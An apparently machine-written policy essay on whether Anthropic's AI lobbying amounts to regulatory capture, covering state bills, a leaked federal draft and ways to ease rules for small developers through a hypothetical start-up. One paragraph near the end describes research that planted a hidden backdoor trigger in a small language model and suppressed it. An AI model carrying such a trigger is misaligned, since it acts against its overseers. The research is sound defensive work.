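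Bruce Yandle's 1983 article about "bootleggers and Baptists" explains why such rules can also attract sincere supporters. Some American states closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers gained a day each week without legal competition. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. On Yandle's account, a self-interested company would support a rule that sincere campaigners also want, then push for details that suit it. The best place to look for self-interest is in those details, where the campaigners and the company want different things. Anthropic could easily employ both kinds of people, and one person can have both motives.

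### From SB 1047 to six more states

In March 2024, Anthropic published an argument for outside testing of the most powerful AI systems. It said that companies' own promises wouldn't be enough, but that governments should start with the smallest policy that would work.

Anthropic's response to California's SB 1047 that summer was more cautious. It offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it, including by narrowing the state's power to penalise poor safety practices before any harm had occurred and by dropping a planned new agency. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

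Amodei gave a fuller account in a post on 7 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he had believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He therefore sketched several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the company's letter proposing amendments, and called Newsom.

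These amendments don't fit the theory of raising rivals' costs very well. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would have had little reason to soften a bill that all the other large developers opposed. But the amendments also made the bill easier for Anthropic to live with, so they are as consistent with ordinary self-interest as with Amodei's explanation.

In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and in September Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law lost several of its stronger provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

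凤凰网 reports that Anthropic then pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei believes the company played a key role in the Illinois law. OpenAI and Google oppose the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts, so Anthropic's support for them is hard to explain as an industry acting together to protect itself.

Anthropic has also spent money on elections, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The main group on the other side, Leading the Future, had raised more than $125 million in 2025 from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Both figures date from before most of the 2026 campaign. Stigler's theory treats such spending as the price of favourable regulation, but AI companies and their investors were funding support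 for opposite policies, so the spending alone doesn't show which side was trying to capture the regulator.

### The Sacks dispute

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser. In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of advanced AI, Sacks accused the company of pursuing a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. He also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

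Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its requirements, and that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because it sells its models to tens of thousands of them. He also said that the company prefers a single federal standard to many state laws.

The reply is convincing about SB 53. By then Anthropic's sales were running at several billion dollars a year, so the law's full requirements applied to Anthropic and not to the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect. The point about customers is weaker. Anthropic gains when start-ups build products on Claude, but a start-up that trains its own model and gives it away competes with Anthropic. A rule could hurt such competitors without affecting the start-ups that build on Claude.

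Sacks has since returned to his broader concern that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI companies, so he had a financial interest in lighter regulation. This interest doesn't make him wrong, but legislators should discount his account of Anthropic's motives about as much as they discount Anthropic's own.

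### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, was unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft's findings section was empty, some penalties were blank and it had three possible titles, including the AEGIS Act. The draft didn't mention Anthropic, but the company confirmed sharing it.

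The draft would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in state laws. It has two tiers and a revenue test of $500 million. Juniper's model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so Juniper would count as a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low for the upper tier. The draft is slightly stricter for Juniper than Anthropic's June framework, which would have placed no duties on it.

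The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay an outside evaluator to assess their models every 180 days. The Commerce Department would enforce these duties.

Safety advocates objected to three parts of the draft, including its treatment of evaluators. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own qualifications, and the department could never set standards for them. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", Hashim reported. Anthropic had warned of the same problem in its framework four months earlier.

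Another objection was that the government would find it hard to stop a dangerous model. Suppose Larkspur's evaluator concludes that Larkspur 5 is about to help someone start a pandemic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the evaluator would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to show the federal district court in Washington that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster as large as California's law specifies, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

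According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm Larkspur, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. If the department won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Commerce Secretary act at once.

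The draft would also displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, much as the FRONTIER Act might. It would go further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a federal law that displaces state safety laws should at least be able to change over time. Under this draft, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

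The draft did improve on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praised its security requirements and its provisions on automated research and on models that escape containment. A law that combined these with the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators would be better than either text.

Cheap, lenient evaluations would have saved money for every large developer, including OpenAI and Google, so raising rivals' costs doesn't explain the draft. Stigler's theory fits better, because the whole industry would have escaped stricter state laws in exchange for a weak federal one. The draft also fits Yandle's account, since the company and the safety campaigners had supported the same general idea until they had to agree on its details.

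After the June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also had a less cynical reason to want courts involved. Hashim thinks the company had been treated arbitrarily and wrote the draft to protect itself. Any developer might reasonably want a judge to check the government's power to impose such restrictions. But fear of an arbitrary government better explains why the draft calls for court orders than why it lets evaluators certify themselves. A hostile administration could misuse a licensing system by rejecting evaluators it disliked, but Congress could prevent much of that with published standards and a right of appeal.

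### Anthropic's answers

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. It didn't include everything the company wanted.

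Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the preemption wording to make it clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress wouldn't vote for a bill that placed no limits on the states. This is probably true and explains why a bill might include preemption, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would offer so much of it before negotiations had started. In June, Amodei had written that preemption should be "surgical".

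Cimino compared the court process for blocking a model to how officials deal with urgent workplace dangers. He agreed that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace accident is limited in a way that losing control of an advanced AI system isn't. He wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, as the FRONTIER Act would allow.

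Cimino also said that the draft wouldn't replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. This needs clarifying because, according to press accounts, the draft would bar any other department, agency or office from suspending a model. The June restrictions relied on an export licensing rule, so it matters a great deal to Anthropic whether the government could still use export controls to suspend a model.

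On the definition of catastrophe, Cimino said that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Anthropic's descriptions of the draft have changed. In October, a spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In his December post, Amodei said it wasn't even a first draft of a complete proposal. He took responsibility for two mistakes: the team had packaged the text to look like a finished bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He said he hadn't read the draft, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law, and that for a real bill he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

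This admission makes it less likely that the draft was Amodei's personal plan to weaken regulation, but the draft could still have done harm. EconoTimes reports that congressional offices had asked for the text, and busy staff often start from whatever wording they have. If one of them had copied the section on evaluators into a bill, the public would have got weak evaluators whether or not Amodei had read it. A company can shape a law for its own benefit without anyone planning to, if its lawyers draft the rules that would be easiest for it to follow.

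The post had almost 1.9 million views by the next morning. Many of the replies asked why the head of a private AI company should design American law. Lobbyists routinely draft legislation, so Anthropic's conduct is less unusual than its chief executive's willingness to describe it. But the practice is a problem in AI policy because few people outside the companies know enough to notice when a bill lacks a safeguard.

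### The November principles

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* appeared about six weeks after the leak. It outlines principles but includes no draft text, and it conflicts with the leaked bill on several points.

| | June framework | Leaked draft | November essay | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Independent; ratings and random assignment suggested | Certify themselves | Work inside the company with employee-like access | Need a government licence |
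| Stopping a model | Several options, most of them tied to specific violations | Commerce Department must persuade a court | Government blocks development past set thresholds if safety hasn't kept up | Commerce Secretary can act at once |
| State laws | Displaced only by an equally strong federal law, and narrowly | Displaced on disclosure, evaluation and incidents; no suspensions for catastrophic risk | States free to go further in most areas | Displaced on disclosure, evaluation and incidents |

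Amodei treats federal law as mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also opposes any weakening of liability, so a developer that obeyed the new law could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care. An industry that had captured its regulator would probably want compliance to protect it from lawsuits, because that protection is one of the most valuable things a large company can get from a safety law.

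Pacing the frontier could still help Anthropic, depending on how the rule works. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI. If the government caps capability and makes every company wait at the cap, OpenAI catches up within three months. If the government instead limits how fast each company can improve its models, Anthropic could keep its lead for as long as the rule lasts. The essay's thresholds look more like the first rule, but its speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves could work like the second.

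The November principles are stronger evidence of what Anthropic is willing to say than of what it will lobby for. Until the company supports a bill that contains them, the leaked draft remains the only full federal text it is known to have written.

### Weighing the evidence

The exemption for small firms is evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to keep start-ups out, but it is weaker evidence than Amodei suggests, because Anthropic loses nothing by exempting companies that don't threaten its business. The June framework would completely exempt Juniper, which is stronger evidence because a start-up with $1.5 billion could become a serious competitor. A company mainly interested in blocking competitors would have chosen a threshold based on money raised.

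Anthropic's proposals would also bind Anthropic, but this is limited evidence against regulatory capture. The company already publishes risk reports and lets METR work inside its offices, so a law requiring both would cost it less than a rival that does neither. Still, the difference of $45 million a year in the earlier example would be 0.09% of sales for a rival with $50 billion in revenue, far too little to affect its prices. The power to block models matters more because it could cost Anthropic billions, and this was the weakest part of the leaked draft.

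*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange between Calvin and Amodei. Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic include the dropped promise to pause, heavy spending on automated AI research, and the draft bill. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better but described much of the rest as ordinary business. He also listed decisions that cost the company money, including supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, applying strict biology filters, delaying Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

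Some items on Amodei's list are better evidence of sincere concern about catastrophes than others. Refusing Chinese customers gives up revenue. Supporting export controls on chips, also on the list, is weaker evidence because the controls hold back Chinese rivals, which would help Anthropic commercially even if they had no effect on safety. The biology filters annoy legitimate customers and offer little commercial benefit. Together these choices make it unlikely that the company is only pretending to be concerned, but a company can be sincere and still protect itself when it drafts a bill.

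Before Anthropic listed on the stock market, Dave Karpf argued that even if Amodei's concern was genuine, the company was already winning the AI race and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. He concluded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei shouldn't decide how fast the industry moves. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued it at about $1.75 trillion. Its shareholders now have a great deal to lose from a law that could take a model off the market. The listing hasn't silenced Amodei, who published the stricter November principles only eleven days later, but it will take longer to see whether shareholders change what the company's lobbyists ask for.

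Many of the critics, such as Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, also have commercial interests, and OpenAI would face the same evaluations as Anthropic. The safety advocates who attacked the leaked draft are harder to dismiss, because they sell no models and had often sided with Anthropic. Their criticism was also specific enough to check against the draft.

The evidence fits a company that sincerely wants regulation but, at least once, drafted it too much in its own favour. The case against Anthropic is weak if capture means keeping small competitors out. But if capture also includes softening the rules for large developers, the leaked draft was an attempt at it, whether or not Anthropic intended that. The attempt hasn't succeeded so far, since no legislator has introduced the draft.

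### Why the effect matters more than the motive

A law can favour large companies even if all its supporters had good intentions. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised in Conversable Economist (2022), gives the example of American drug approval. Requiring companies to prove that a drug is safe and works may benefit patients overall, but large firms can bear the cost much more easily than small ones. Peltzman makes a similar point about the 2010 bank safety rules, whose costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

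A greedy AI company could also support a rule that prevents a pandemic. The bootleggers' greed didn't change how much people drank on Sundays. Legislators therefore can't tell whether a proposal is good by deciding whether they trust Amodei.

Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open-weight models while seeking to ban everything that makes them good. If a future open model failed the tests that Amodei proposes and the government blocked it, Anthropic would have one fewer cheap competitor, even if his only concern had been biological weapons. The law would be justified if the model added a serious danger and would be harmful protectionism if it didn't, so the quality of the tests matters much more than Amodei's reasons for wanting them.

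Anthropic's motives matter when legislators have to rely on its word. They can't easily check its private evidence about biological risks, and they may not notice what its lawyers have left out of a draft. They can reduce this dependence by asking government scientists to verify the evidence, having their own lawyers write the text, and publishing any wording that companies send them. The October leak accidentally made such wording public, and Anthropic promised to rewrite its preemption clause within four days.

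## How could the rules spare small developers, and at what price?

Legislators can protect small developers by exempting them from expensive rules. This does little harm to safety as long as small developers don't build dangerous models. Legislators could instead regulate any model with a dangerous ability, whoever made it, but then a small team might face duties it can't afford. Researchers and officials have suggested several ways to avoid this choice, but not all of them work.

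### A cheap model with a dangerous ability

Sorrel, an imaginary start-up with 30 employees, has raised $40 million and spends half of it on training an open-weight model. Arcee, a real company, has done much the same. Data Phoenix's *Arcee AI released a 400B parameter open source Llama 4 Maverick challenger* describes it as a 30-person start-up, and The Decoder reported that it trained the base model for Trinity-Large-Thinking in 33 days on 2,048 chips. The training cost roughly $20 million, about half of Arcee's venture capital.

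The example's figures on danger are invented. On a test of the practical biology needed to make a pathogen, novices with a search engine solve 15% of the tasks, Sorrel's model solves 60%, and Larkspur 5 solves 65%.

If Sorrel used as much compute as Arcee, about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would reach only 1.3% of the usual US threshold, so it could publish the weights without telling anyone about the test. Larkspur would need a safety framework and outside checks for a model that is only slightly better at biology and that it can still monitor and withdraw.

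A trigger based on capability would change this. King suggests that a model should also count as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any one of several benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. That change alone would give Sorrel only the FRONTIER Act's basic duties, because the money tests would still apply. If Congress dropped those tests for dangerous models, Sorrel would also need a compliance audit and an IVO, which is the burden critics fear. At an illustrative $5 million a year, compliance would use up Sorrel's remaining $20 million in four years, even if the company paid no salaries.

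### Should the law look at the company or the model?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large companies rather than particular models. It might cover a company based on its yearly spending on AI research, for example. Regulators could then look at everything the company does, including how it guards against sabotage by its own staff.

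They also think that direct capability triggers are hard to write. Experts disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. New ones are also likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A main purpose of regulation is to discover these dangers, so a law that applied only after someone had identified them would start too late.

This argument is strong for deception, where experts dispute what the experiments mean, but weaker for biology, where testers can at least compare how novices do with and without a model's help. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that direct triggers might work once models show clearly dangerous properties. Their own approach relies on frontier models costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, so it would not cover Sorrel.

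A capability trigger could also release harmless models from the rules. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which will no longer be among the most capable. Maldonado wants CAISI to define the frontier by the relevant dangers and update the definition regularly. The tests would have to be specific because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area even if it scores poorly in general.

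### A cheap test before an expensive one

A capability trigger works only if someone tests every model that might meet it. If testing is voluntary, the trigger gives Sorrel a reason not to test, because a high score brings new duties.

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposes testing in two stages. Developers would first run a fast, automated test that covers many dangers. Only models that showed a possible problem would need a thorough evaluation, probably by human experts. To keep the first stage manageable, legislators could require it only above a low compute threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP. *Beyond Training* recommends using compute for this kind of preliminary screening, but not for governing a model after training.

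Suppose 200 models a year cross that line, and 10 of them could help someone make a pathogen. At an illustrative $5,000 each, the quick tests cost $1 million. They flag 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 19 of the 190 harmless ones, and full evaluations of those 28 at $500,000 each cost $14 million. The total is $15 million, compared with $100 million for fully evaluating all 200. A more sensitive test that caught the tenth dangerous model might flag 38 harmless ones and raise the total to $25 million. Anthropic prefers to err toward flagging too many models, so some teams with harmless models would have to wait for a full evaluation.

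*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents doing biological work, suggests what the quick test could contain. Its tasks include designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot. The paper recommends automated scoring where possible, then scoring by another AI model, with human experts as a last resort. Practical tasks matter because Anthropic's models already pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. A list of factual questions might soon flag almost every capable open model, so the first stage would save little.

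### Free government testing

Sorrel would still need a full evaluation, but the government could provide it free to developers below a revenue limit. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI. The federal draft from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for the office, enough to pay for the 28 evaluations in the example seven times over. Staff would be harder to find than money. If each evaluation took as much work as METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic, the 28 evaluations would occupy about 16 people full time.

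Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would require the Energy Department to start a testing programme within 90 days. Some of the tests would be classified, which most private evaluators couldn't offer. But the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Sorrel wouldn't benefit.

Free testing moves the cost from Sorrel to taxpayers, which is reasonable because the public gets most of the safety benefit. The bigger risk for Sorrel is delay. An open model may lead its rivals for only a few months, and a slow agency could take up most of that time. Congress could let developers release a model if the agency hadn't finished testing it within 60 days. That would protect Sorrel, but a dangerous model might then be released because an understaffed agency missed the deadline.

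### Competing private regulators

Government could also leave the testing to private firms and regulate those firms. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the state set the outcomes it wants, license several private regulators that can achieve them, and require developers to hire one. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, though they published the paper's first version in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

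In their example for biological weapons, every developer of a frontier model, open or closed, would have to hire a licensed testing company by a set date. An expert group would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model didn't help terrorists make certain toxins. It would keep checking their work and could revoke a licence. Because developers could switch between testing companies, those companies would have a reason to invent faster and cheaper tests. In theory, testing companies couldn't win business by being lenient, since they would all have to meet the government's standard.

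Private regulation works best when the government can measure the outcome. For self-driving cars, it can compare the accident rates of vehicles under different private regulators. It can't compare rates of AI-assisted pandemics, so it would struggle to spot a lenient regulator. The FRONTIER Act's licensing system has the same weakness.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge such failures. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight and little liability for their mistakes before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Federal Aviation Administration's underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, wants the FRONTIER Act to give government more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

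A competitive market of regulators also needs enough customers, and Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies developing a certain kind of AI can't support one. Exempting small developers therefore weakens the market, but covering them makes them pay for the regulators' services. Competition might reduce Sorrel's bill from $500,000 to $300,000, but the company would still need expert testers for several weeks.

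### Shared tests

A public set of tests would let small developers spend less on expertise. According to *BioTIER* (2026), most frontier companies run their own proprietary biosecurity evaluations, while existing benchmarks are often small or narrow. Sorrel can't use Larkspur's tests, so it would have to hire specialists to write its own if there were no public ones. With public tests, it could check its model partway through training and change the data before spending the whole $20 million.

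Shared tests have two weaknesses. Developers can train their models to do well or badly on published questions, and a realistic question about pathogens may itself contain dangerous information. A government office could avoid both problems by keeping some questions secret and testing models on its own machines.

A test with a clear pass mark can also measure the wrong thing. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of acceptable ones. Small companies can easily understand such a rule, but it would be nearly useless for an open-weight model, because users can remove the model's refusals. A shared biology test would have to measure what Sorrel's model can do after someone has tried to remove them.

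### Fine-tuning and staged release

Relief for fine-tuning helps teams that build on another company's model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that developers leave out the compute behind open resources that already existed. A three-person team that adapted a frontier model to legal work would then count only the small amount of compute it added. The paper also recommends excluding work done solely to reduce risks to society, so that developers wouldn't move closer to a threshold by making a model safer.

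However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Leaving out the original run therefore ignores almost everything that made the model capable. A team that restored dangerous knowledge to a filtered model would get the same relief as the legal team. A narrower, safer exemption would let fine-tuners skip the full evaluation unless they add material on a listed danger or weaken a safeguard. Sorrel trained its model from scratch, so it wouldn't qualify under either rule.

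Staged release would give Sorrel time, because it could sell filtered access through its own servers for a few months while testers examined the weights. The US House bill already supports a version of this for larger models, because publishing the weights can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new public report. Sorrel would earn some money from access, but it would have to pay for servers and might lose users to an open rival. The protection would end once Sorrel published the weights, and a few months is probably too short to prepare for a new pathogen.

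### Movable thresholds and European help

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, using broad capability tests to set them. The more cautious *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that never passed, would have had the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to its definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, and left the decision to Congress.

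Movable thresholds keep a law up to date, but they can't separate Sorrel from harmless teams of the same size. To cover Sorrel's model, regulators would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 10^24 FLOP, which would also cover the non-profit Ai2's OLMo 2 32B and the Swiss consortium's Apertus. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead proposes a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold would spare more small developers but miss more models like Sorrel's.

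The European Union has a more flexible system. Maldonado notes that the Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself as algorithms and chips improve. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, so it could cover Sorrel's model without covering Apertus.

The Act tries to make compliance easier for small companies instead of exempting them. European start-ups get priority access, normally free, to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test AI products under official supervision. The Act's introductory text says small developers of general-purpose models should have simpler ways to comply, and the Code of Practice lets them ask the AI Office for support. These concessions would save Sorrel some legal work, but a designated model would still need testing, security and incident reporting. The concessions would help much more if the AI Office also paid for the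 evaluation.

### Small copies of large models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest helping small developers by requiring any company that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, be trained on the same data and on the large model's answers, and come with a permissive licence. If Larkspur 5 had 2 trillion parameters, its analog would have between 10 billion and 100 billion. Researchers could study the analog's inner workings for ways to make the original safer, and start-ups could build on it.

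Some safety methods transfer between models. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, found a pattern of internal activity that suppressed it, and adapted that pattern to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5% in the larger models. But the largest model was only six times the size of the smallest, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its smaller analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models.

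They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. That looks too low if the analog must use all of the original's data. They allow 5,700 hours of chip time for the basic training, enough for roughly 170 billion tokens at the chip speed assumed earlier. Training on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $1 million, which Larkspur could still easily afford. The company might object more to revealing what it had learned about data and training.

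An analog can't replace an evaluation, because a small model's failure at a biological task is weak evidence of whether the large one would succeed. An analog also wouldn't reveal anything about Sorrel's model. The proposal would help small developers compete and researchers study safety, but cheap, dangerous models would need a different rule.

### Which designs ease the conflict?

| Design | Result for Sorrel | Main price | Effect on the conflict |
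|---|---|---|---|
| Size exemption | Releases the model untested | Nobody learns of the danger in time | Moves the cost to possible victims |
| Capability trigger with full duties | Pays about $5 million a year | The market may lose a competitor | Moves the cost to Sorrel |
| Quick test first | Pays a few thousand dollars, then needs a full evaluation | Missed dangers and false alarms | Eases it for harmless teams |
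| Free government testing | Pays nothing for the evaluation | Public money and possible delay | Eases it |
| Shared tests | Can find the problem during training | Developers may train for the test | Eases it |
| Competing private regulators | Pays a market price | Leniency that government can't detect | Mostly moves it |
| Fine-tuning relief | No change | Some dangerous modifications escape | Moves it |
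| Staged release | Sells hosted access first | Slower open release | Eases it for a while |
| Movable compute threshold | Covered along with harmless models | Less certainty for developers | Moves it |
| European help | Full duties if designated, with support | Official time and money | Eases it slightly |
| Analog models | Gets another model to build on | Large developers reveal more | Leaves it unchanged |

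The most promising combination is a quick test for every fairly capable model, followed by a free government evaluation for small developers whose models fail it. Financial thresholds would still determine which developers need yearly audits and regular risk reports. Sorrel would then have duties related to its model's biological capabilities, but it wouldn't need a compliance department.

This doesn't help if the full evaluation confirms the danger. Sorrel could keep the model on its own servers, but it would have to give up open release, which may be why customers and investors chose Sorrel. It could instead remove the dangerous material from the data and retrain, but that would use up its last $20 million. Filtering the data at the start would have added less than 1% to the computing cost, so small developers need access to the tests before they begin training. The government could also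 lend computing time to a team that followed the testing rules and still had to retrain. That would cost up to $20 million for a model like Sorrel's, but it would give small developers a reason to report a bad result instead of hiding it.
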